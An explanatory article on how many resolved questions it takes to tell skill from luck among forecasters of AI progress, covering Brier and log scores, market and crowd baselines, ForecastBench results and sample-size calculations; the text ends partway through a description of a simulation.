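# How many resolved questions it takes to tell a skilled forecaster of AI progress from a lucky one

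## What is a forecasting track record, and what would count as skill?

A forecasting track record is a list of the probabilities someone gave to future events, along with the outcomes. Meteorologists have kept such records since the middle of the twentieth century, and forecasting tournaments later extended the practice to world affairs. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched a competition in which several research teams gathered forecasts from many people on the same geopolitical questions. One team, the Good Judgment Project, identified its most accurate participants and called them superforecasters. People who had forecast well tended to forecast well afterwards, so a track record is some evidence of skill. The strength of that evidence depends on how many questions the record includes and how those questions are related.

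Governments, companies and foundations rely on human and machine advisers to tell them where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading, and the advice they most need often concerns events decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median AI expert on its panel expects most of the panel to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens before 2100 at all. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Nobody can check the 2050 forecast in time to act on it. The same survey also asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete by the end of 2026, and a new model came close to the experts' median answer before the survey closed. People who rely on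 an adviser now can at least check the forecasts that come due within weeks or months, and treat accuracy there as some evidence of good judgement about the rest. That inference is open to doubt, and it cannot be made at all unless the near-term record is informative.

### AI progress questions

An AI progress question is about AI capabilities, compute, spending or adoption. It has a fixed date and a resolution rule, which specifies the source that settles the answer and how to read that source.

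Many such questions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Manifold is a prediction market where users trade play money. Its question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves to the highest score Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. Traders choose among eight ranges, from below 155 to 185 or more. If Epoch AI changes its method, the official year-end scores count, and whoever resolves the question may adjust them to keep them comparable.

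Another kind of question concerns time horizons. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on software tasks and reports the task length, in human working time, at which each agent succeeds with a stated reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to that length. Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* resolves yes if METR estimates, during 2026, that some model has a horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May 2026 METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, six minutes above the threshold.

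Manifold's question on spending, *Will combined 2026 AI capex from {AWS, Azure, GCP, Meta, Oracle}*, is whether the capital expenditure of five companies will exceed $300 billion in 2026. It resolves from the annual reports they file by 28 February 2027. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, gives estimates of more than $130 billion in a single quarter for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone. At that pace, those four companies would spend more than $500 billion in a year, so anybody forecasting after those estimates came out could score well on the question.

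Forecasting questions can also concern physical infrastructure. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) is about the largest data center that any company plans to build in the United States by the end of 2030. The rule specifies Epoch AI's data as of about 5 p.m. Eastern time on the closing day and names the table column that gives power in megawatts.

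Questions need precise resolution rules. If two reasonable people could resolve a question differently, its score depends on the resolver as much as the forecaster. Manifold's *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027* therefore counts cash spending and excludes finance leases unless a company's guidance includes them, which can change the total considerably. By contrast, FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) depends heavily on what the reader considers "significant". Even a question with a clear rule can become unresolvable. A 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category that year, leaving the question without a resolution.

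### The Brier score

The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, (f − o)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) give this formula in *ForecastBench*, a regularly updated test of how well AI systems forecast, and note that a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. A question with several ranges can be scored the same way if it is turned into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the index will reach 170.

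Suppose an adviser gives an event a probability of 0.80 and a rival gives it 0.70. If the event happens, the adviser scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and the rival scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not happen, the adviser scores 0.80² = 0.64 and the rival scores 0.70² = 0.49.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
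| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities because a forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports q should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p, so reporting a more cautious or bolder probability than p makes the expected score worse.

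Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The same formula splits the score into luck and error if p stands for the true chance, meaning the best probability anyone could have given with the information available at the time. For an event with a true chance of 0.80, the first term is 0.16. Even a perfect forecaster averages that score, because the event will either happen or not. The rival's error of ten percentage points adds only (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.01 on average, while the adviser scores either 0.04 or 0.64 depending on the luck of a single outcome.

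Three questions in the 2025 survey show how luck can affect a score. They asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for autonomy. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions that all resolved yes are very little evidence of whether the forecasts were sensible.

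The main alternative is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened (some writers drop the minus sign, so that higher is better). A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0.999 to an event that fails to happen gets a log score of 6.9, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1. One rash answer can therefore dominate a short record, which is a reason to prefer the Brier score for short records and to look at the log score when near-certain claims matter most.

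### Skill and performance

Psychologists who study forecasting tournaments distinguish performance from skill. Performance is the score a forecaster got on particular questions at particular times. Skill is a lasting tendency to give probabilities closer to the true chances than other people do. Nobody observes skill directly. In classical test theory, the relation between the two is X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T is the person's true level, and E is an error that changes from one test to the next.

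If E averages out to zero, a long enough record will reveal T. For E to average out, forecasters must answer the same questions, or an analyst must adjust for how hard the questions were. Forecasters must also answer at the same time, since forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the 2025 survey was still open. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the announcement lifted the best known score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered afterwards started from the higher number. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who had answered before o3, though his skill was the same in both rankings.

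Even when two forecasters answer the same questions on the same dates, the worse one can get the better score. Suppose there are ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 0.80. The adviser says 0.80 every time, and the rival, which could also be a crowd forecast or a market price, says 0.70 every time. The adviser's edge on a question is the rival's Brier score minus the adviser's, which is 0.05 when the event happens and −0.15 when it does not. If eight of the ten events happen, the adviser finishes ahead by 8 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.10. If seven happen, the adviser finishes behind by the same amount. The worse forecaster wins whenever seven or fewer events happen, which has a 32% chance.

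Records that short are common. The 2025 survey asked 421 people eleven questions, only ten of which resolved. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came 3rd, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Epoch AI describes both as having serious credentials, and their high ranks are what one would expect if skill matters. But among 421 people, some with no special skill would also finish near the top, and ten questions are too few to tell them from the skilled forecasters. The scores also did not separate people by their long-run views. The AI Futures Project found that those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

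### Significance level, power and standard error

Someone judging skill from a track record can mistakenly credit a forecaster who has no edge or miss one who does. The significance level is the risk of the first mistake that they are willing to accept, by convention often 5%. Power is the probability that a test detects a real edge of a stated size, and many researchers aim for 80%.

The ten questions show the tradeoff between the two. If the true chance is 0.75, halfway between the forecasts, the adviser and the rival do equally well on average. If it is 0.80, the adviser does better on average. The table gives the chance that the adviser passes each of three possible tests in both cases.

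| The adviser passes if the event happens in | Chance of passing with no edge | Chance of passing with a real edge |
|---|---|---|
| at least 8 of 10 questions | 53% | 68% |
| at least 9 of 10 questions | 24% | 38% |
| all 10 questions | 6% | 11% |

Under the loosest of these tests, which requires only that the adviser finish ahead, a forecaster with no edge passes more than half the time. Requiring a clean sweep lowers the false alarm rate to about the conventional level, but a truly better adviser then fails nine times in ten. No threshold makes both errors rare without more questions or a larger edge.

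The standard error is how far an average would typically fall from its true value if the exercise were repeated with new questions of the same kind. For independent questions, it equals the standard deviation of a single result (its typical distance from the mean) divided by the square root of the number of questions. The adviser's edge is 0.01 on average, and its standard deviation is 0.08, because each result is either +0.05 or −0.15. Over ten questions the standard error is 0.08/√10, or about 0.025, which is two and a half times the edge. Over a hundred questions it is 0.008, still nearly as large as the edge.

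Karger and colleagues note that an earlier tournament, in which a group of twelve language models rivalled a human crowd, had too few questions for much statistical power, so it could easily have missed a real difference. On a random set of 200 questions, they found that superforecasters beat the best language model of 2024 with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a gap at least that large would have a probability below 0.1% if there were no real difference. A few hundred questions can therefore be enough to detect a large gap. However, many of the forecasts in their benchmark concern the same data series at different dates, so a surprise in one may well carry over to the next.

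Anyone judging an adviser's forecasting record on AI therefore needs to know how many resolved questions it takes to distinguish an edge of realistic size from luck. They also need to know how many independent questions the record is equivalent to if one cause, such as the pace at which companies scale up their models, settled a dozen of its questions at once.

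## Why score an adviser against a crowd or market instead of by its Brier score?

A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Someone who gives every event its true chance p still averages p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 0.05 and 0.25 when p is 0.50. Suppose one adviser answers only easy questions, each with a true chance of 0.05, and always says 0.23, which is 18 percentage points too high. The average score is 0.0475 + 0.18², or about 0.08. Another adviser answers harder questions, each with a true chance of 0.72, and always says 0.72. That adviser averages 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, which is the best possible average on those questions.

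Easy questions are common in real records. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested AI forecasting systems on ForecastBench questions, including 200 from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Only about 12% of those 200 resolved yes, so someone who answered 12% to every one would have had a Brier score of about 0.11. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance.

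A person's mean Brier score depends on which events they forecast, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out, so forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by being selective. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) works out the incentive exactly. To lower an average of p(1 − p), with p below one half, a forecaster should answer only questions with a true chance below p or above 1 − p. A forecaster with an average of 0.16, for example, has a p of 0.20 and should skip every question with a chance between 20% and 80%, even when they know the chance precisely. An adviser on AI who followed this rule would avoid the uncertain questions, on which people most need advice.

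*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually adjust scores for question difficulty. One simple way is to compare the adviser with a baseline, another forecast made on the same question at the same time.

### The edge over a baseline

If the baseline gives probability b, the adviser gives a, and the outcome is o, the adviser's edge on the question is (b − o)² − (a − o)². If the true chance is p, the expected edge is (b − p)² − (a − p)². Both expected Brier scores include the term p(1 − p), which cancels in the subtraction, so the expected edge depends only on how far each forecast is from the true chance. When the true chance is 0.80, the adviser who says 0.80 has an expected edge of 0.01 over a rival who says 0.70. Some competitions reverse the sign and call the result the relative Brier score, so lower is better there.

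The subtraction also removes much of the luck. On one of these questions, the adviser's Brier score is either 0.04 or 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The rival's is either 0.09 or 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the two answered separate questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.24² + 0.16²), or about 0.29 per question. On the same questions it is only 0.08, because an upset worsens both scores. Getting the same standard error from separate sets would take 13 times as many questions.

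Karger and colleagues use an extreme case to explain the gain from a paired test. If one model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question, the test will detect the difference no matter how much the two models' scores vary from question to question. In their own results, superforecasters scored 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.076 to 0.116) and the best language model scored 0.122 (0.099 to 0.146). The intervals overlap, but the paired comparison gave a p-value below 0.001.

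A paired comparison needs a baseline from the same time as the adviser's forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the 11 preceding forecasts from different people and subtracts that median's Brier score from the forecaster's. Pairing does not make the questions independent, because a single surprise can give an adviser who expects faster scaling than the crowd an edge on many of them.

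When all forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, because the baseline's score is the same for everyone. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, found identical rankings in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds. The edge is still useful on a shared set because an edge of zero means the adviser did as well as the baseline, and a person judging a single adviser needs that reference point. The edge also helps compare forecasters who answered different questions.

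### Scores that adjust for difficulty

The table shows several related scores that forecasting platforms and researchers use, each calculated for the adviser who says 0.80 when the baseline is 0.70 and the true chance is 0.80. The baseline comes from the only other participant for the peer score and from the market for the difficulty-adjusted score.

| Score | Formula | Adviser's average |
|---|---|---|
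| Brier score | (a − o)² | 0.16 |
| Edge | baseline's Brier score − adviser's Brier score | 0.01 |
| Brier skill score | 1 − (adviser's average Brier score ÷ baseline's average Brier score) | 0.06 |
| Peer score | 100 × (log of the adviser's probability for what happened − the others' average log) | 2.6 |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | adviser's Brier score − market's Brier score (lower is better) | −0.01 |
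| Brier Index | 100 × (1 − √average Brier score) | 60 |

The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement in Brier score over a reference forecast, so it depends heavily on the choice of reference. With a reference of 50% on every question, the adviser in the table scores 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36 instead of 0.06. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) uses the observed base rate as the reference. If 80% of the events happen, forecasting 80% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.16 and the adviser's skill score falls to zero, though no forecaster could have known that base rate in advance.

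The ratio is also biased in small samples, according to earlier statistical work cited by Vaticinus Research, which uses the difference in scores instead. Averaging the ratio question by question also rewards exaggeration. The baseline's forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so dividing by that score gives more weight to improvements when the event happens. An adviser who believes the chance is 0.80 would maximise the expected ratio by reporting about 0.96. The edge keeps the incentive to be honest, because the analyst subtracts the adviser's score from the baseline's, which the adviser cannot affect.

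Metaculus, a forecasting platform, publishes a Peer score, which compares a forecaster with the others on the same question, and a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with chance. Because chance is a weak standard, the Baseline score still reflects most of the difference in difficulty between questions. The Peer score removes that difference but depends on who else took part, so the same forecast scores higher among novices than among experts.

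Another weakness of the Peer score is that a forecaster can get a positive score without beating the crowd forecast. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90, and a third reports their average, 0.70. The third person's Peer score is about 4 if the event happens and about 29 if it does not. Anyone who copies the group's average will outscore the average member, because averaging cancels some of the individual errors.

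ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted Brier score is designed to compare forecasters who answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two ways of estimating a question's difficulty. For market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. The adjusted score is therefore the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, which is the edge with its sign reversed, plus a constant that returns it to the usual scale.

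Dataset questions, which the organisers generate automatically from series such as share prices and temperatures, have no market price, so the organisers fit a two-way fixed effects model to the scores. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, a forecaster effect, a question effect and an error. A question counts as hard if forecasters did worse on it than on their other questions. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.05 on one question and 0.10 on a second, while B scores 0.15 on that second question and 0.30 on a third. Their raw averages are 0.075 and 0.225, a gap of 0.15. But only B answered the third question, so the 0.30 could reflect a hard question or a bad forecast. The model therefore estimates the gap from the question they share, which gives 0.05.

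That example also shows that the method is fragile when few questions overlap. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who had answered in July 2024. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison between them depends entirely on other models that answered questions in between. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, makes the same criticism in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

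The market adjustment relies on a different assumption, that a forecaster's edge does not depend on how hard the question is. Dominus (2026) tested this in *The Copier Line* on 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench. On questions where the market's Brier score was higher, the average forecaster's was higher by only about two thirds as much, so the average forecaster compares better with the market on questions that are hard for the market. The average forecaster also did best relative to the market on questions priced closest to 50%. An adviser could therefore gain by choosing uncertain questions. The effect was much smaller among strong entries, and correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' result.

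The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, used simulations to compare several scores in a methodology addendum. Dominus reports how closely each score's ranking of the simulated forecasters matched their true ranking, measured by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Score | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
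| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.64 |

The institute was testing a score it had designed itself, though it included cases in which the market and the forecasters found different questions hard. The advantage over the ordinary Brier score also depends on forecasters answering different questions, since the two scores rank people identically on a shared set. Advisers whose records on AI consist of whatever questions happened to come up will usually have answered different ones.

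### The score for copying the price

An adviser who submits the market price has an edge of zero on every question, whatever the outcome. This zero isn't visible in ForecastBench's published scores because the leaderboard shows the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index, on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. They later corrected a claim that it is strictly proper. On a single question, the index rewards a forecaster for reporting 0% or 100%, though the distortion is already small with ten independent questions.

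On 11 August 2026, the market's average Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.0769. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the price on the day forecasts were due would have an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. The questions forecasters receive include a price ten days older, and copying that would give an index of 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better. The superforecasters were 4.7 points above 70.9, and the best AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, was 5.7 points above. But after allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus finds none that demonstrably beats the price.

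Dominus measured how much the market price helps a model by comparing runs in which the organisers gave their own models the same questions with and without it. Across 30 runs, the median improvement with the price was 15.7 index points, and 29 runs improved. Without the price, the models had a median index of 51.5, little better than answering 50% to everything. With it, they reached 68.1, still less than they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might credit the models with skill, when almost all of their improvement over answering 50% came from the price in the prompt.

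Some models appear to copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A high correlation does not prove copying, since a model could reach a similar number by its own reasoning or by looking up the current price. The superforecasters had the same prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

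Another problem with the index is that it changes even when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters made forecasts only once, in July 2024. On the 57 resolved market questions from that round, their average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the difference is fixed at 0.0173. But the index adds back the market's average Brier score on the whole pool of questions, which keeps growing, and the index fell as harder questions resolved.

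| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' edge over the market | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score on the pool | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Index for submitting the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

A reader comparing the two published figures would conclude that the superforecasters got 4.7 points worse. Their margin over the price also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, because the formula's square root compresses differences as scores rise. It is safer to quote the edge itself, along with the score that copying the price would have earned.

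An overconfident adviser can have a zero or negative edge and still have useful information that the market price lacks. Suppose the market price is 0.50, the adviser's forecast is 0.95, and the true chance is 0.70. The adviser's expected edge is 0.20² − 0.25², or about −0.02, but the average of the two forecasts is 0.725, which is close to the true chance.

Vaticinus Research measured this by fitting a statistical model to the price alone and checking how much the fit improved after adding the forecaster's probabilities. For language models, the improvement was close to zero in 25 rounds between 2024 and 2026, with no upward trend. For superforecasters, it was about 75 times larger, but that figure comes from a single round with 23 forecasters. Both results concern forecasts on general subjects and may not carry over to questions about AI.

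### Choosing a baseline for AI progress questions

The simplest baseline is to assume that nothing changes, and for some subjects it is hard to beat. Murphy notes that share prices move almost at random, so the best forecast that a share will close higher on a later date is about 50%, and the best system in that study did no better than chance on such questions. But an AI record, the highest score anyone has reported, can rise and cannot fall. A no-change baseline might give a 0.05 chance that a record will pass some threshold when the true chance is 0.80. An adviser who says 0.50 would then have an expected edge over the baseline of 0.75² − 0.30², or 0.47, just for noticing that AI improves.

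Extrapolating the trend makes a stronger baseline. Suppose the best score on an index is 150, it has been rising by 12 points a year, and past extrapolations have typically missed by 4 points. The trend predicts a score of 162 in a year. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of reaching 160 by then is 69%. Anyone can do this calculation for any question with a data series, and can publish the method before the first forecast. However, the result depends on how many years of data the trend covers, and the calculation ignores news. A trend line fitted before OpenAI announced o3 would have missed the model's jump on FrontierMath.

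A crowd forecast reflects only the news its members had when they answered, so an adviser who answers after an announcement like o3's can gain an edge through timing alone. The crowd also has to be large and should exclude the adviser's own forecast, since an adviser who is one of five participants can move the baseline.

Market prices are usually the strongest baseline available because they update whenever someone trades, but in a market with few traders the price can be weeks out of date. If such a market still shows 0.50 when the true chance is 0.80, an adviser who says 0.70 has an expected edge of 0.08. That is eight times the edge a perfect forecaster would have against a market at 0.70, and it mostly reflects the lack of trading. Karger and colleagues prefer questions with active trading for ForecastBench because they tend to be better questions. Many AI progress questions attract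 little trading, and on Manifold the traders use play money. Whoever sets up the comparison should therefore set a minimum level of trading in advance and use a trend or a crowd as the baseline when a market falls below it.

An adviser's measured edge depends on when the market price was taken. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, Dominus found that the price on the due date had an average Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier. An adviser with no skill who copied the due-date price and was scored against the older one would show an edge of 0.0076, three quarters of the skilled adviser's edge in the running example. The gap could be larger on AI questions, since a single model release can settle several of them in a day.

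Organisers also have to decide whether the adviser may see the price. Hiding it tests independent judgement, and ForecastBench keeps a separate leaderboard for models without the market forecast or any outside tools. But hiding the price is becoming harder because, as Bastani and colleagues point out, more capable models could search for the relevant market themselves. It is also the wrong test for most people who rely on an adviser, since they can look up the price for free and want to know what the adviser adds to it. The cleaner design is to record the price at the time of the forecast, show it to the adviser, and score the adviser against it.

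Scoring also needs a rule for questions the adviser skips. When a model failed to answer a market question, Karger and colleagues originally substituted the crowd forecast from the due date, which gives the model an edge of zero on that question. This is a sensible default for an adviser on AI. If skipped questions stay in the average, the adviser gains nothing by avoiding hard questions, and answering only those where the baseline looks weak raises the average by less than it would if skipped questions were left out.

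The size of an adviser's edge depends on the baseline. Murphy compared systems with a baseline that used the market price where one existed and a historical base rate for the dataset questions. Converted from index points into Brier scores, the best system's edge was about 0.008 over the market prices and about 0.035 over the base rates. Only the edge over the base rates was statistically significant. The comparison is loose because the questions differed as well as the baselines, but it fits the formula.

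The table shows the effect for a perfect adviser, who says 0.80 when the true chance is 0.80, against baselines of increasing strength.

| Baseline's forecast | Average edge | Standard deviation of the edge | Edge divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

An edge over a weak baseline is easy to detect, but an adviser who has one may know nothing that the reader couldn't have found in the latest market price. Comparing the adviser with a strong baseline tests for knowledge worth paying for, but the evidence accumulates slowly. Halving the distance between the baseline and the true chance halves the ratio in the last column. The record then needs about four times as many questions to show the edge equally clearly, because the standard error shrinks only with the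 square root of the number of questions.

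## How many independent questions separate skill from luck?

The number of questions needed depends on how large an adviser's average edge is compared with the luck in a single question. The true chance p, the baseline's forecast m and the adviser's forecast q determine both. The calculation assumes the questions are independent, meaning the outcome of one gives no information about the others.

### The formula

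On a single question, the edge is (m − 1)² − (q − 1)² if the event happens and m² − q² if it does not. In the running example, the market price is 0.70 and the adviser's forecast is 0.80, so the edge is either 0.05 or −0.15. Multiplying out the squares shows that the two values always differ by 2(q − m), twice the distance between the forecasts.

The mean edge is (m − p)² − (q − p)², as before, or 0.01 in the example. The edge has two possible values, 2|m − q| apart. Its standard deviation is that distance multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 in the example. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the same mean and variance for the gap between any two forecasters' Brier scores.

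A record passes a one-sided test at the 5% level if its average edge is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, because an average that follows a normal distribution would rise that far by luck only 5% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, the adviser's true edge must be another 0.842 standard errors higher, because an average falls further than that below its true value 20% of the time. The mean edge μ must therefore equal 2.487 standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation σ divided by √n, so the number of questions is

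n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² ÷ μ²

The squared constant is about 6.185. In the example, σ² ÷ μ² is 0.08² ÷ 0.01² = 64, so the record needs about 6.185 × 64 ≈ 396 questions. An adviser who answered 25 AI progress questions every quarter would need about four years to answer that many.

With fewer questions, the better adviser will usually still finish ahead of the market, but often not by enough to pass the test. The last column of the table gives the smallest edge a test could detect with 80% power if the standard deviation stayed at 0.08.

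| Independent questions | Chance that the adviser finishes ahead | Power of the test | Smallest detectable edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 22% | 0.028 |
| 100 | 87% | 35% | 0.020 |
| 200 | 95% | 55% | 0.014 |
| 396 | 99% | 80% | 0.010 |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 97% | 0.007 |

The normal approximation is close at this size but not exact. With 396 questions, the adviser passes if the event happens at least 311 times. An adviser with the real edge passes about 79% of the time. If the true chance is 0.75, the adviser has no edge but still passes about 6% of the time instead of 5%. Holding false alarms to 5% and power to 80% takes about 440 questions.

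Stricter tests need even more questions. A two-sided test, which can also detect advisers who are worse than the baseline, needs about 500. A one-sided test with 90% power needs about 550. Using the log score instead of the Brier score makes little difference, since the same calculation gives about 434.

Substituting the expressions for μ and σ into the formula makes the distance between the two forecasts cancel, which leaves

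n = 6.185 × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − h)²

where h is the point halfway between the baseline's forecast and the adviser's. The adviser has a real edge only if the true chance is on the adviser's side of h, and the further it is past h, the fewer questions the record needs. In the running example h is 0.75, so the true chance is only five percentage points past it.

The next table shows how many questions it takes to distinguish an adviser who always reports the true chance from baselines that miss it by different amounts.

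| True chance | Baseline misses by 0.05 | Baseline misses by 0.10 | Baseline misses by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,470 | 620 | 155 |
| 0.80 | 1,580 | 396 | 99 |
| 0.90 | 890 | 223 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 470 | 118 | 30 |

A pricing error of a given size takes fewer questions to detect when the event is nearly certain, because outcomes vary less. But the same error is a worse mistake for such events. A market at 0.85 when the true chance is 0.95 overstates the chance of failure threefold, and active markets probably do this less often than they price an even chance at 0.60. The smallest entry is also the least reliable, because 30 questions with a true chance of 0.95 should produce only one or two failures, too few for the normal approximation to work well.

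### When the adviser is only partly right

An adviser may have information that the market price doesn't reflect and still misjudge how much it matters. Suppose, as before, that the price is 0.70 and the true chance is 0.80, but the adviser reports a different number.

| Adviser's forecast | Mean edge | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0.04 | 176 |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.08 | 396 |
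| 0.85 | 0.0075 | 0.12 | 1,583 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.16 | no number is enough |

If the market price is 0.70 and the true probability is 0.80, forecasts of 0.75 and 0.85 are equally far from the truth and earn the same average edge over the price. The 0.85 forecast needs nine times as many questions to show that edge, because the standard deviation grows with the forecast's distance from the price. A forecast of 0.90 is on the right side of the price but has no edge, because it is as far from the truth as the price is.

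The cautious adviser also passes the test sooner than the perfect one, which creates a bad incentive. An adviser whose contract depended on a statistically significant record would benefit from reporting 0.75 while believing 0.80, and the reader would lose a quarter of the available edge. Anyone judging a record should therefore look at the size of the edge as well as whether the record passes the test.

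Many advisers will know more than the market on only some questions. If an adviser has the running example's edge on one question in four and copies the market price on the others, the average edge falls to 0.0025 and it takes about 1,600 questions to tell skill from luck. The adviser departs from the price on about 400 of those, nearly the same number as before. Copied prices add no evidence, so it makes more sense to count an adviser's departures from the baseline than to count all the questions.

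Skill is harder to detect in an adviser who disagrees with the price on every question but is right only some of the time. Suppose the adviser always says 0.80 against a price of 0.70, the true chance is 0.80 on three quarters of the questions, and the price is exactly right on the rest. The adviser gains 0.01 on average where the price is wrong and loses 0.01 where it is right, for a mean edge of 0.005. Detecting that edge now takes about 1,700 questions. If the price were right on half of the questions, the gains and losses would cancel and the adviser would have no edge.

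### Checking the formula against simulations

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true chances and so knows who the better forecaster is. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions, which Aldous says is roughly the size of the real ones he knew of. The true chances ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.10, with ten questions at each. One contestant reported the true chance, and a rival's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. The table gives the chance that the perfect forecaster got the better score, next to the chance predicted from the mean and standard deviation above.

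| Rival's error | Aldous's simulation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 89% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 99% | 99% |

The small differences probably arise because Aldous cut forecasts off at 0 and 1, which changes the rival's errors at the extremes. On his mixture of questions, detecting a rival with errors of 0.10 would take about 414 questions at 80% power, close to the 396 in the running example. The chances are similar when both contestants make errors. A forecaster with errors of 0.10 beat one with errors of 0.15 in 78% of his simulations.

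In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse ran a simulation with less regular errors. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1. A perfect forecaster reported them exactly, while noisy forecasters added random errors to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Bosse chose log odds because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much larger change in confidence than moving from 50% to 55%. The errors had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1. He scored every forecaster with the log score and used a paired t-test to compare each noisy forecaster with the perfect one.

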